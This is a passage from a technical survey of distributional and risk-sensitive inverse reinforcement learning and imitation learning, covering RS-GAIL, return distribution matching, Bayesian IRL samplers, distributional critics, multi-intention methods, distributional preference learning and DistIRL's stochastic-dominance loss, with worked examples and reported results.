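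where r is whichever reward makes this gap largest for the learner's current policy. J is the average return, E stands for the expert and π for the learner, and λ, which an outer search chooses, sets the weight on the tail. As in GAIL, the full objective also includes an entropy bonus and a penalty on the reward. With λ = 0, it reduces to ordinary occupancy matching.

We can interpret the CVaR terms using occupancy measures. To compute a CVaR at level ¼, we can discard the best three quarters of runs and multiply the probabilities of the rest by 4. These reweighted runs have their own occupancy measure, and their average return is the CVaR. RS-GAIL therefore compares sets of reweighted occupancy measures instead of one ordinary measure for each policy.

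Lacotte and colleagues prove that two occupancy measures can be within a Wasserstein distance of δ while the CVaRs at level α differ by δ/α or more. The difference can be this large because a small mismatch may affect only the worst few runs. At a level of 5 per cent, it can be at least 20 times the mismatch. With a history-dependent expert, the CVaRs can differ even when δ is zero. In the Rich and Poor example, the expert's CVaR at level ¼ is 1 and the Markovian copy's is 0.

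They tested RS-GAIL on four control tasks with added noise. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, one of the two pushes sometimes had a random strength, from nothing to eight times the normal force. The expert had learned to maximise a mix of mean and CVaR. These are the average scores of the last 100 policies in training, with the CVaR at level 0.3:

| CartPole | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
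|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 333 | 296 | 315 | 319 |
| CVaR | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |

GAIL came fairly close to the expert's mean but had a much worse tail, and RS-GAIL closed about half of the gap in the tail. But much of GAIL's deficit seems to come from unstable training. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the ten best policies for each measure, GAIL's CVaR rose to 258, against 229 for RAIL and 278 for RS-GAIL. On Hopper, RAIL and RS-GAIL nearly tied on the combined score they both optimise. The Hopper expert had learned without regard for risk, so we can learn little from this result about imitating a cautious expert.

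Estimating tails also takes more data. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task, whereas the original GAIL experiments they compare against used between 1 and 20. If α is 0.3, only about 30 of the 100 runs carry direct information about the tail.

Lazzati and Metelli have two further objections to both RAIL and RS-GAIL. The first is that a mean and a single CVaR describe only a small part of a return distribution. For example, suppose one policy returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, while another returns 3 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. Both have a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 1 at level ½, but only the second can return 0.

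Their other objection is that both methods produce Markovian policies. In the example with Rich and Poor, a Markovian policy can match the expert's mean of 1 or its CVaR of 1 at level ¼, but not both. It has the right mean only if it takes each payment in Last half the time, which makes its CVaR 0. It has the right CVaR only if it always takes the payment of 1, which raises its mean to 1.5. No Markovian policy can represent the expert's behaviour, so a better training procedure would not help.

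### Matching the whole return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli propose to match the entire return distribution instead. They call the problem return distribution matching. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises

W(return distribution of π, return distribution of the expert)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and both distributions use the expert's reward. Their main results assume that the learner knows this reward. They also assume a finite number of states S and actions A, a fixed number of steps H, and rewards between 0 and 1. If the distance is at most ε, the variances of the returns differ by at most 4Hε, in addition to the bounds on means and CVaRs given earlier.

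Searching through all history-dependent policies would be hopeless, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with H. Lazzati and Metelli therefore consider only policies that depend on the time step, the current state and the reward earned so far. They prove that one of these policies always has exactly the expert's return distribution, even if the expert's behaviour depends on other parts of its history. The policy is

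π(a | s, g, h) = share of cases in which the expert takes a at step h, among those in which it is in state s and has earned g

The learner and the expert start in the same state with a total of zero. If they are equally likely to be in each state with each total at step h, they take each action equally often from each such combination. The action determines the reward to add to the total, and the same transition probabilities determine the next state, so the two are also equally likely to be in each state with each total at step h + 1. The match therefore continues to the end of the run.

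In the example, the expert in Last always takes 1 if the total is 0 and 0 if the total is 1. A policy that depends on the total can do the same, which makes its return always 1.

The total can take too many values. If every combination of state, action and time step has a different reward, each history may produce its own total, and tracking the total is no easier than tracking the history. Lazzati and Metelli solve this by rounding each reward to the nearest multiple of a small number θ, which leaves only about H/θ possible totals. With five steps and θ = 0.05, for example, there are 101. Rounding changes a reward by at most θ/2 and a return by at most Hθ/2. The expert's and the learner's returns can both be off by this much, so the final distance is at most Hθ.

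### Why not a stricter distance?

The rounding is harmless because the Wasserstein distance hardly changes when returns shift slightly. Total variation distance treats 1 and 1.0001 as completely different outcomes, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make learning practically impossible.

In their proof, each combination of state, action and time step has a different power of ten as its reward, so we can read off the whole run from the digits of its return. To match the return distribution in total variation, a learner therefore has to match the probability of every complete run.

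At each step, the expert moves at random to one of S − 1 equally likely states, so there are (S − 1)^(H−1) possible sequences of states. The expert always takes the same action until the last step, where its choice can depend on the entire sequence. If a sequence isn't in the recordings, the learner can only guess the expert's last action. Even with (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 recordings, about 1/e (37 per cent) of the sequences would still be missing. Any algorithm then has an average total variation error of at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, on some problem of this kind. With 11 states and 11 steps, this would be true even after almost ten billion recordings. The lower bound applies even if the algorithm is given the reward and the transition probabilities.

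The same problem is easy under the Wasserstein distance because the rewards are so small that all the returns are nearly equal. It therefore hardly matters which action the expert takes at the end.

### Two algorithms

Lazzati and Metelli's first algorithm, RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning), works from recordings alone and doesn't need the transition probabilities:

1. Round the rewards and compute the running total at every step of every recorded run.
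2. Count how often the expert took each action at each combination of time step, state and running total.
3. Use these frequencies as the policy, and choose evenly among all actions for combinations that never occurred.

This is ordinary behavioural cloning with the running total added to the state. To get within a Wasserstein distance of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

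S H⁶ (A + ln(1/δ)) ln(1/δ) / ε³

recordings, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The best comparable bound for ordinary imitation is on the order of S A H³ ln(1/δ)/ε². Halving the error may therefore take eight times as much data instead of four times. Lazzati and Metelli conjecture that the extra factor of 1/ε is unavoidable, but they have no lower bound to prove it. They also acknowledge that the sixth power of H may be larger than necessary.

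The second algorithm, RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions), doesn't copy the expert's actions at all:

1. Compute the rounded return of each recorded run, and use the resulting frequencies as an estimate of the expert's return distribution.
2. Among the policies that track the running total, find one whose return distribution is as close as possible to this estimate.

The second step is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its main unknowns are the frequencies with which the learner is in state s with total g at step h and takes action a. These form an occupancy measure for an enlarged MDP whose states include the running total. The constraints on such a measure are linear equations, and the return distribution is a linear function of the last step's frequencies. A few extra variables make the Wasserstein distance linear too.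 For each combination of state, total and step, dividing each action's frequency by the combination's overall frequency gives the policy's probability of taking that action.

Lazzati and Metelli still use occupancy measures, but they add the reward earned so far to the state. They can then determine the return distribution from the measure.

RS-KT needs on the order of H² ln(1/δ)/ε² recordings, however many states and actions there are, because it estimates only a single cumulative curve. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2c²) samples are enough to get within c of the true curve everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. Returns lie between 0 and H, so the area between the estimated and true curves is then at most Hc. The proof uses c = ε/(4H) because the estimation error enters twice and half of the allowed error is reserved for rounding. With five steps, an error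 of 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 3,000 recordings.

By comparison, ordinary imitation can need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even with known transitions, but it doesn't assume a known reward. A learner that knows both the reward and the transitions could find the policy with the highest average return without any demonstrations. RS-KT uses the demonstrations only to learn which return distribution to aim for, and it may reach that distribution with actions the expert would never take.

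### What the simulations found

Lazzati and Metelli compared their algorithms with behavioural cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that uses known transitions. Both of these produce Markovian policies. For each setting, they generated 50 random problems with random experts and drew three sets of recordings for each number of recordings. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the expert's return distribution after 10,000 recordings. The first four rows have history-dependent experts, and θ is 0.05 unless the row gives another value:

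| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behavioural cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| The same, with θ = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50 states, 5 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, Markovian expert | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

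In the first setting, cloning's error falls only from 0.072 with 300 recordings to 0.068 with 10,000, so the remaining error comes from the restriction to Markovian policies. The restriction matters more over 20 steps, when the expert has more history to respond to. With 50 states, it matters much less, and cloning does slightly better than RS-KT.

If the expert is Markovian, plain cloning works best at every number of recordings tested. With 20 recordings, its error is 0.085, against 0.102 for RS-BC and 0.118 for RS-KT. Tracking the running total wastes data in this case because the expert ignores it. Cloning also doesn't require knowing the reward.

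Coarse rounding harms RS-KT much more than RS-BC. RS-BC still copies the expert's actions, so a wrong total only makes it less accurate about when the expert takes them. RS-KT is designed to match a distribution of rounded returns, and even an exact match may give the wrong distribution of true returns. With rounding fine enough to cause no error, both algorithms reached 0.004 in the smallest setting.

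RS-KT's theoretical advantage should appear in large problems. With 300 states, RS-BC's error was 0.169 after 20 recordings and still 0.166 after 10,000. Solving RS-KT's linear program would have taken too long at this size, so Lazzati and Metelli did not run the full algorithm. They measured only its first step, estimating the return distribution, where the error fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Apart from rounding, the final policy's error can be at most twice that of the first step, so the result supports the theory.

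The history-dependent experts in these simulations chose actions with probabilities that came from random weights applied to their past states and actions, so they weren't managing risk. The results therefore show that history-dependent policies can matter a lot, but not how much they would matter for a human investor or driver. Lazzati and Metelli didn't test their algorithms on real data.

### When the reward is unknown

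In IRL, the observer doesn't know the reward, so it can't track a running total. Lazzati and Metelli therefore also study a stricter goal: matching the expert's return distribution under every possible reward. They look for the policy that minimises the largest Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's, over all rewards between 0 and 1.

On the order of S A H³ ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, again ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution within ε under all rewards at once. This is about as many as the best bound for ordinary imitation requires, so the number of demonstrations is not the obstacle. The proof rounds the rewards to a grid, which leaves a finite number of reward functions, and then chooses enough demonstrations to make the estimates accurate for all of them.

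But the learner must then find a policy that fits all of these distributions. Tracking the running total no longer works, because a different reward gives a different total. Lazzati and Metelli assume a computational oracle, a procedure that finds such a policy no matter how hard the search is. They prove that, given the oracle and the transition probabilities, the resulting policy is within 2ε of the expert under every reward. They leave open whether any practical algorithm could replace the oracle.

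A policy that exactly matches the expert's return distribution under every reward must also match the probability of every run, because one of those rewards, the one made of powers of ten, gives each run its own return. The polynomial guarantee is possible only because it allows an error of ε in the Wasserstein distance.

As a compromise, if the observer knows that the reward is one of d candidates, the learner can track a running total for each. RS-KT still needs few recordings, since the number grows only with the logarithm of d, but its linear program grows exponentially with d. With five steps and θ = 0.05, one candidate gives 101 possible totals and three candidates give about a million combinations. The same approach works if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights.

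Even with a known reward, return distribution matching gives the learner a target for only one environment. If the expert with rent to pay now won 90 per cent of its gambles, it would pay the rent in 95 per cent of runs, but a learner still aiming for the old return distribution would pay it in only 75 per cent. Predicting the expert's new behaviour would require knowing its attitude to risk, which this method doesn't infer.

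Lazzati and Metelli also assume that the state, action and time step determine the reward. This excludes the version of Gamble that always leads to Pot. In that version, the recordings don't show whether the expert won, so the observer can't compute the running total even if it knows the exact odds of each payment.

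## Which quantity does a distributional method model as random?

Return distribution matching describes the spread of an expert's returns, but it treats the reward as fixed and, in its main form, as known. Researchers also call methods "distributional" when the randomness is in the observer's knowledge of the reward, a learner's estimate of its returns, the reward on each occasion, or differences between people. These methods solve different problems, and we can't tell which problem a method solves just from seeing that it outputs a probability distribution.

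### A distribution over fixed rewards

Bayesian IRL assumes that the expert has one fixed reward, which the observer doesn't know. The observer starts with a prior, which gives every candidate reward a probability, and updates it to a posterior after seeing demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. In their example, the expert's action in one state leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of the three would explain why the expert keeps taking that action.

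Their model gives the expert's action this probability under a reward R:

Pr(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Z

Q* is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses how good the observer believes the expert is at choosing. The posterior is then

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Π Pr(aₜ|sₜ,R)

where P(R) is the prior and the product runs over the recorded choices. Multiplying the probabilities requires a policy that doesn't depend on the history, so the model excludes the expert who gambles only when it can't otherwise pay the rent.

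Z should be the sum of exp(αQ*) over all actions, which depends on R, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant that cancels when their algorithm compares two rewards. Suppose an expert chooses Steady, with γ = 1 and payments of m in Middle, h in High and l in Low. The numerator is exp(αm), which doesn't contain h or l. If Z is constant, the choice of Steady is therefore no evidence against a huge payment in High. Later methods use the full sum instead of a constant.

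The prior can encode what the observer already knows. A Laplace prior suits problems where most states have a reward near zero, and a beta prior suits problems with a few valuable goals. Ng and Russell's algorithm penalizes large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, so the penalty acts as that prior.

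More data narrow the posterior only where different rewards would lead to different behaviour. Suppose Gamble has even odds and the expert chooses it as often as Steady. The observer starts with independent normal priors for m, h and l, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. From unlimited data, the observer learns only that m = ½h + ½l. The standard deviation for h falls only from 1 to 0.91, or from 10 to 9.1 if all three priors have a standard deviation of 10.

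Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a learner who wants the highest average return needs only the posterior mean of the reward. For any fixed policy, the average return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as computing it from the posterior mean. The rest of the posterior matters only for other purposes, such as avoiding actions that would be very bad under some plausible reward, or deciding which demonstration to ask for next.

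### Computing the posterior

We can rarely calculate the posterior exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the space of rewards and accepts or rejects each step according to the posterior. For each new reward, it has to solve a planning problem to find the new values of Q*, but it saves work by starting from the previous solution.

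Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes values of Q* and derives the reward from them:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max Q*(s′,a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′

This takes one step and no planning. ValueWalk then uses the reward to compute the prior and the values to compute the probability of the demonstrations. A correction factor accounts for the change from values to rewards. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the slope of the posterior to make larger steps. These are the seconds per effective sample on grids of three sizes:

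| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better sampler gives a 13-fold gain, and working with values gives a further 24-fold gain. Bajgar and colleagues compared the samples on the smallest grid and found no significant difference between the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk posteriors.

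In that grid, the expert heads for a corner that has a reward of 10 and ends the run. The posterior includes both positive and mildly negative rewards for this corner, because an expert might also go there to escape worse states. In the samples, the corner's reward is negative only when other rewards are negative too. A single estimate, or a separate range for each state, would not show this connection.

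ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took 2 to 19 hours on simple control tasks, while AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) took one to five minutes. AVRIL fits a normal distribution to the rewards instead of sampling, but it keeps only one estimate of Q*, which makes its posterior too narrow.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) try to combine the speed of AVRIL with the accuracy of ValueWalk. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a joint normal distribution over the values of Q*, and derives the distribution of rewards from it. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for AVRIL's. QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from the screen, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which produces no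 posterior, scored 20.0 and 740.

Bajgar and colleagues also looked for cautious policies by maximising CVaR at a level of 0.1, which here is a policy's average score over the worst tenth of rewards in the posterior, not the worst tenth of runs. They scaled the scores so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 100. When they evaluated every policy with ValueWalk's posterior, maximising CVaR raised the worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1 for ValueWalk and from 49.0 to 49.7 for QVIRL. Both gains are smaller than the margins of error. A policy that was optimal for the true reward scored −4.1 on the same measure because it did not avoid states about which the demonstrations gave little information.

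### Does a distribution make the problem well-posed?

Ju (2019), in *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also replaces the single reward with a distribution, but fits the distribution directly to the data instead of updating a prior. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, or a neural network applied to them, and the weights W are random. In slightly simplified notation, the method looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

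average over O of ∫ g(O|W) h(W|Θ) dW

where h is the density of the weights and g is the likelihood of a set of demonstrations O. Each O contains at least a fixed share of all the demonstrations, 95 per cent in the main experiments. Ju averages over these subsets to reduce the effect of unrepresentative demonstrations, such as a driver's personal habits.

The integral is too hard to compute, so the algorithm uses a Monte Carlo version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden quantities:

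1. Draw several sets of weights from the current distribution, and pair each with a random O.
2. Move each set of weights a few gradient steps towards a better fit with its O, using a maximum-entropy model.
3. Fit a mixture of three normal distributions to the adjusted weights, and make this the new distribution.
4. Repeat with twice as many draws, until the parameters barely change three times in a row.

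Ju tested the method on objectworld, a 10-by-10 grid with 25 coloured objects where 30 per cent of moves go in a random direction. The reward is 1 near both a red and a blue object, −1 near a red object but not a blue one, and 0 elsewhere. The error, again the value lost by optimising the inferred reward, was 48.9 for maximum-entropy IRL and 33.7 for Ju's method with a weighted sum of features. With neural networks, the errors were 31.1 and 11.3 respectively.

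These are large improvements, but Ju gives one figure for each method, with no margin of error, and used only the mean of the learned distribution. The comparison therefore suggests that the search finds a better single reward, which Ju attributes to escaping local optima, but it doesn't test the shape of the distribution. Another experiment drew several different-looking rewards with errors of about 10.2, but kept only draws whose error was below a threshold. Computing that error requires the true reward, so a real observer couldn't select rewards this way.

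Ju claims that the new problem is well-posed, meaning that it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. We can check uniqueness from the objective. Let G(W) be the average of g(O|W) over the subsets O. The objective is the average of G(W) under the distribution h, so it is highest when h puts all its probability on the weights with the highest G. The optimal distribution therefore has no spread if one set of weights is best, but if several tie, any division of the probability among them is optimal and the solution isn't unique.

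IRL is ambiguous because different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose an expert chooses evenly between Steady and Gamble, and g separates the expert's choices from luck. Payments of 1, 2 and 0 for Middle, High and Low then fit the behaviour as well as payments of 1, 1 and 1, so the data don't determine how much probability each set of payments should get. That depends on the starting point, the number of gradient steps, the size of the subsets and the choice of three normal distributions. Unlike a single reward, a distribution can represent the ambiguity, but its shape partly reflects the observer's choices. The same is true of a Bayesian posterior, which is unique only once someone has chosen a prior.

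### A distributional critic around a fixed reward

Many reinforcement learning systems train a policy network together with a critic network, which estimates how good each action is. An ordinary critic estimates the average return, and a distributional critic estimates the return distribution. An IRL method can use a distributional critic and still infer one fixed reward for each state and action.

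Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, add such a critic to the approach of IQ-Learn. For any fraction τ, their critic outputs an estimate Z(s,a;τ) of the corresponding quantile of the return. The method averages 24 of these quantiles to get Q:

Q(s,a) = Σ (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ) Z(s,a;τᵢ)

It then derives the reward from Q as IQ-Learn does. The other new part is a penalty that keeps rewards close to two targets, λ_E for the expert's state-action pairs and λ_L for the learner's. LS-IQ, the method of Al-Hafez and colleagues, uses fixed targets such as 1 and −1. In RIZE, each target moves towards the current average reward of its own group. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the optimal reward for a given policy lies between

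min(λ_E, λ_L) − 1/(2c) and max(λ_E, λ_L) + 1/(2c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.5 and their starting targets of 10 and 5, this range runs from 4 to 11. The limits make training more stable, but they don't make the reward more informative. If the learner matches the expert, the two targets meet and every pair gets the same reward, which is again a constant that explains nothing.

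RIZE's published algorithm trains the critic only on a loss that depends on Q, the mean of the critic's quantiles. For Gamble, quantiles of 0 and 2 have the same mean as quantiles of 1 and 1, so they give the same loss. Standard distributional reinforcement learning instead uses a loss that pushes each output towards its own quantile. RIZE's objective therefore doesn't require the critic to learn the true spread of returns, and the inferred reward depends on the return distribution only through its mean.

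The distributional critic nonetheless seems to help. Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE with 3 and 10 demonstrations on five simulated walking and running tasks and on a robotic hand that uses a hammer. RIZE solved the Humanoid task, while cloning, IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and two other methods failed. With three demonstrations, replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one worsened performance on all six tasks, and RIZE then fell short of the expert on Humanoid and the hammer task. They attribute the benefit to richer information about uncertainty. Since the loss depends only on the mean, it is more likely that averaging many outputs makes the network easier to train.

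A distribution can also help when the system acts. *Risk-sensitive MPCs with Deep Distributional Inverse RL for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Isele and colleagues, 2022) infers a "distributional costmap" from demonstrations, which gives a distribution over costs for each place around the car. A controller that plans ahead uses this map to avoid risky routes. In the driving simulator CARLA, the controller had fewer collisions than other learning-based methods. This work is hard to classify. Wu and colleagues list it in their text with RIZE among methods that use a distributional critic, but their comparison table groups it with Bayesian methods, which model uncertainty about the reward and do not learn a return distribution.

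### A reward that varies on each occasion

If Gamble leads to Pot, which gives a new reward of 2 or 0 each time, the reward itself is random. A posterior over Pot's average reward can't represent that randomness, however much data the observer has. Suppose the observer knows that Middle gives a reward of 1, and a soft expert with σ = 1 chooses Steady and Gamble equally often. The observer infers that Pot's average reward is 1. With a broad prior, the posterior for this average has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000, while the standard deviation of the reward itself remains 1.

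The two distributions also lead to different decisions. After 10,000 choices, the average payment in the worst tenth of the posterior is about 0.96, so caution about the observer's uncertainty over what the expert wants gives little reason to avoid Gamble. But the worst tenth of actual payments are all 0, and this kind of caution does not protect against them.

Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for QVIRL. Their model allows random rewards, but its expert chooses by average returns, so the demonstrations carry information only about the average reward. A more flexible posterior wouldn't solve the problem, because an expert who ignores the spread of Pot's payments would behave the same way whatever the spread was. If an observer put independent priors on the average and the spread, the posterior for the spread would equal its prior.

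The method must therefore assume an expert whose choices depend on more than the average. Wu and colleagues make this assumption in DistIRL, which learns a reward distribution for each state and action by comparing whole return distributions. In one version, a neural network outputs the mean, spread and skew of each reward.

Their derivation partly mixes the two meanings, because it starts with a prior over rewards and calls the learned distribution an approximate posterior. But they compare that distribution with measured variation in dopamine, so they evidently want it to settle at the true spread of the rewards rather than narrow as data accumulate.

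### Variation between people

Demonstrations often come from several people who want different things. Suppose half of them always choose Steady and the other half always choose Gamble. The pooled frequencies are the same as for one person with no preference, so a method that fits a single reward would infer that the two actions have equal value, which isn't true for anyone in the group.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer several rewards without knowing how many there are or which demonstrations share one. They assume that a single reward explains each demonstration from start to finish. The probability that a demonstration belongs to group k is then proportional to

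Mₖ · Π πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

where Mₖ is the number of other demonstrations in the group and πₖ is the group's policy. A new, empty group has a small constant in place of Mₖ, so it can win a demonstration that fits no existing group. The algorithm draws a group for each demonstration from these probabilities, deletes groups that become empty, and adjusts the rewards. The reward networks share their early layers, so that every group helps to learn which features matter.

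Each recording must contain enough choices to show which group it came from. Suppose two groups are equally large, and one chooses Steady 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A recording of one Steady choice is only 9 times as likely to come from the first group as from the second. A recording of nine Steady choices and one Gamble is about 43 million times as likely to come from the first. If rewards varied between choices within a recording, grouping whole recordings would not reveal the variation.

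Comparisons between a language model's answers raise the same problem. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and use their judgements to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score. These judgements may depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or criteria. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when they do, a single score ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer beats the others on average.

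Ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win can give a different order from ranking them by average value. Suppose every judge values answer A at 1 and answer C at 1.5, while half the judges value answer B at 2 and the other half value it at 0. A and B have the same average value, but A beats B half the time and never beats C, so it wins 25 per cent of its comparisons. B beats each of the others half the time, so it wins 50 per cent. If we add two poor answers that every judge values at about 0.5, the judges' values for A and B don't change, but A beats both new answers and its share rises to 62.5 per cent. A then ranks above B, whose share stays at 50 per cent.

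Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of scores, for example a normal with its own mean and variance. It fits these distributions so that a score drawn for one answer exceeds a score drawn for another about as often as judges prefer the first answer. In the example, C always beats A but beats B only half the time, which the model can fit if B's scores vary widely and A's do not.

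The spread is visible here because each judge already knows how much they value B when they compare it with C. An expert who chooses Gamble doesn't yet know what Pot will pay, so the choice can depend on the average alone. However, the model draws the scores for different answers independently, so it doesn't show whether the judges who like B also like another answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the method to judgements that mixed two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The spread of the learned score distributions helped reveal where the criteria conflicted. Ranking answers by the low end of these distributions instead of the mean also made the choices less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

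In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) learn a set of reward functions instead of a separate distribution for each answer. For every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour one should match the share of people who do. Each function scores all the answers, so the set can represent how people's opinions on different answers are correlated. As with the groups of demonstrations, the method needs no labels that identify the judges.

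### Distributionally robust methods

Distributionally robust methods have a similar name but a different aim. They choose the policy with the best worst-case result over a range of ways the data or environment could differ from training. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang's *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021), for example, guards against noisy demonstrations.

Suppose Gamble wins with probability 3/4 in the recordings, γ = 1, and the payments are the usual 1 for Steady, 2 for a win and 0 for a loss. Gamble's average return is then 1.5, so a learner that uses the recorded probability chooses Gamble. A robust learner that allows for a winning probability as low as 0.4 gives Gamble a worst-case value of 0.8, so it chooses Steady. Every payment is still fixed and known, and the robust learner doesn't have to learn a distribution of rewards or returns.

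The methods that do model a distribution differ as follows:

| Kind of method | What is random | What it learns | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian and stochastic IRL | Which fixed reward the expert has, from the observer's point of view | A distribution over reward functions | Many rewards fit the same behaviour |
| Distributional critic | The return, while the reward stays fixed | Return quantiles and one reward | Inaccurate or unstable value estimates |
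| Reward distribution learning | The reward on each occasion | A distribution of rewards for each state and action | The same action in the same state can pay different amounts |
| Multi-intention IRL and distributional preference learning | The reward or score from one person or context to another | Several rewards, or a distribution of scores for each answer | Pooled data hide disagreement |

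## How is a reward distribution learned by comparing whole return distributions?

DistIRL, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps Ho and Ermon's max-min objective but changes how the reward is chosen. It searches for a reward that makes the expert's returns at least as good as the learner's at every quantile, from the worst runs to the best, rather than one that increases the expert's lead in average return.

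### First-order stochastic dominance

A return X first-order stochastically dominates a return Y if

F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z

which means that X is no more likely than Y to end up at or below any threshold. If Gamble paid 2 or 1 with equal probability, it would dominate Steady, which always pays 1. With the usual payments of 2 or 0, neither dominates the other.

Hadar and Russell showed in 1969 that X dominates Y exactly when every non-decreasing utility function gives X at least as high an average utility as Y. To see why, we can consider a utility that jumps from 0 to 1 just above some threshold z. Its average is the probability of a return above z, which is 1 − F(z). Dominance means that X does at least as well as Y on every such step function, and we can build any other non-decreasing utility by adding steps together. The straight line u(z) = z is also non-decreasing, so dominance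 implies that X's mean is at least as high as Y's. Neither Steady nor Gamble dominates the other, because someone who needs at least 1 prefers Steady, while someone who needs 2 prefers Gamble.

Dominance therefore leaves many pairs of returns unranked, and *Beyond Expectations* gives this as one reason machine learning has made little use of it. Dominance can't rank two different distributions with the same mean. If one cumulative curve never rises above the other, the area between them is the difference in means. When the means are equal, that area is zero, so the curves must be identical.

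Dominance is easiest to justify as a goal for the learner. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) trains an imitator to dominate the demonstrations across a range of reward functions, by pairing its runs with demonstrated ones. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people's rankings of a system's outputs, and guarantees improvements for individual users with different preferences without estimating a reward function. DistIRL instead assumes that the expert's return should dominate the learner's under the right reward, and searches for a reward that makes this true.

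### The loss

DistIRL measures how far the expert falls short of dominating the learner:

L = ∫ [F_E(z) − F_π(z)]₊ dz

where E stands for the expert and π for the learner, and [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the thresholds at which the expert is more likely than the learner to do badly. Wu and colleagues prove that the same quantity can be computed from quantiles:

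L = ∫ [F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v)]₊ dv, with v running from 0 to 1

Suppose that the expert takes Steady and the learner takes Gamble. The gap between their average returns is zero. From z = 0 to 1, F_E is 0 and F_π is ½, so there is no violation. From z = 1 to 2, F_E is 1 and F_π is still ½, so the violation is ½ over a length of 1, and L = 0.5. By quantiles, the learner's worse half of outcomes is 1 below the expert's and doesn't count. Its better half is 1 above, which again gives L = 0.5. (An earlier version of the paper subtracts the cumulative curves in the opposite order, which contradicts its own quantile formula.)

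Since [x]₊ is half of |x| + x, we can also write the loss as

L = ½ · (Wasserstein distance) + ½ · (learner's mean − expert's mean)

The loss therefore combines the mean gap of ordinary IRL with the distance that Lazzati and Metelli minimise. Unlike the mean gap, it can't be negative. Once the expert dominates the learner, the two terms cancel, so increasing the expert's lead further doesn't reduce the loss.

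Wu and colleagues considered using a statistical distance on its own. Most distances would tie every policy update to the expert's return distribution, which depends on the reward that the method is still trying to learn. They expect errors to compound as a result, and standard distributional reinforcement learning would no longer apply. Their full objective is

max over π, min over r: L(π,r) + H(π) + ψ(r)

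where H and ψ are the same entropy and penalty terms as in Ho and Ermon's version.

### The training loop

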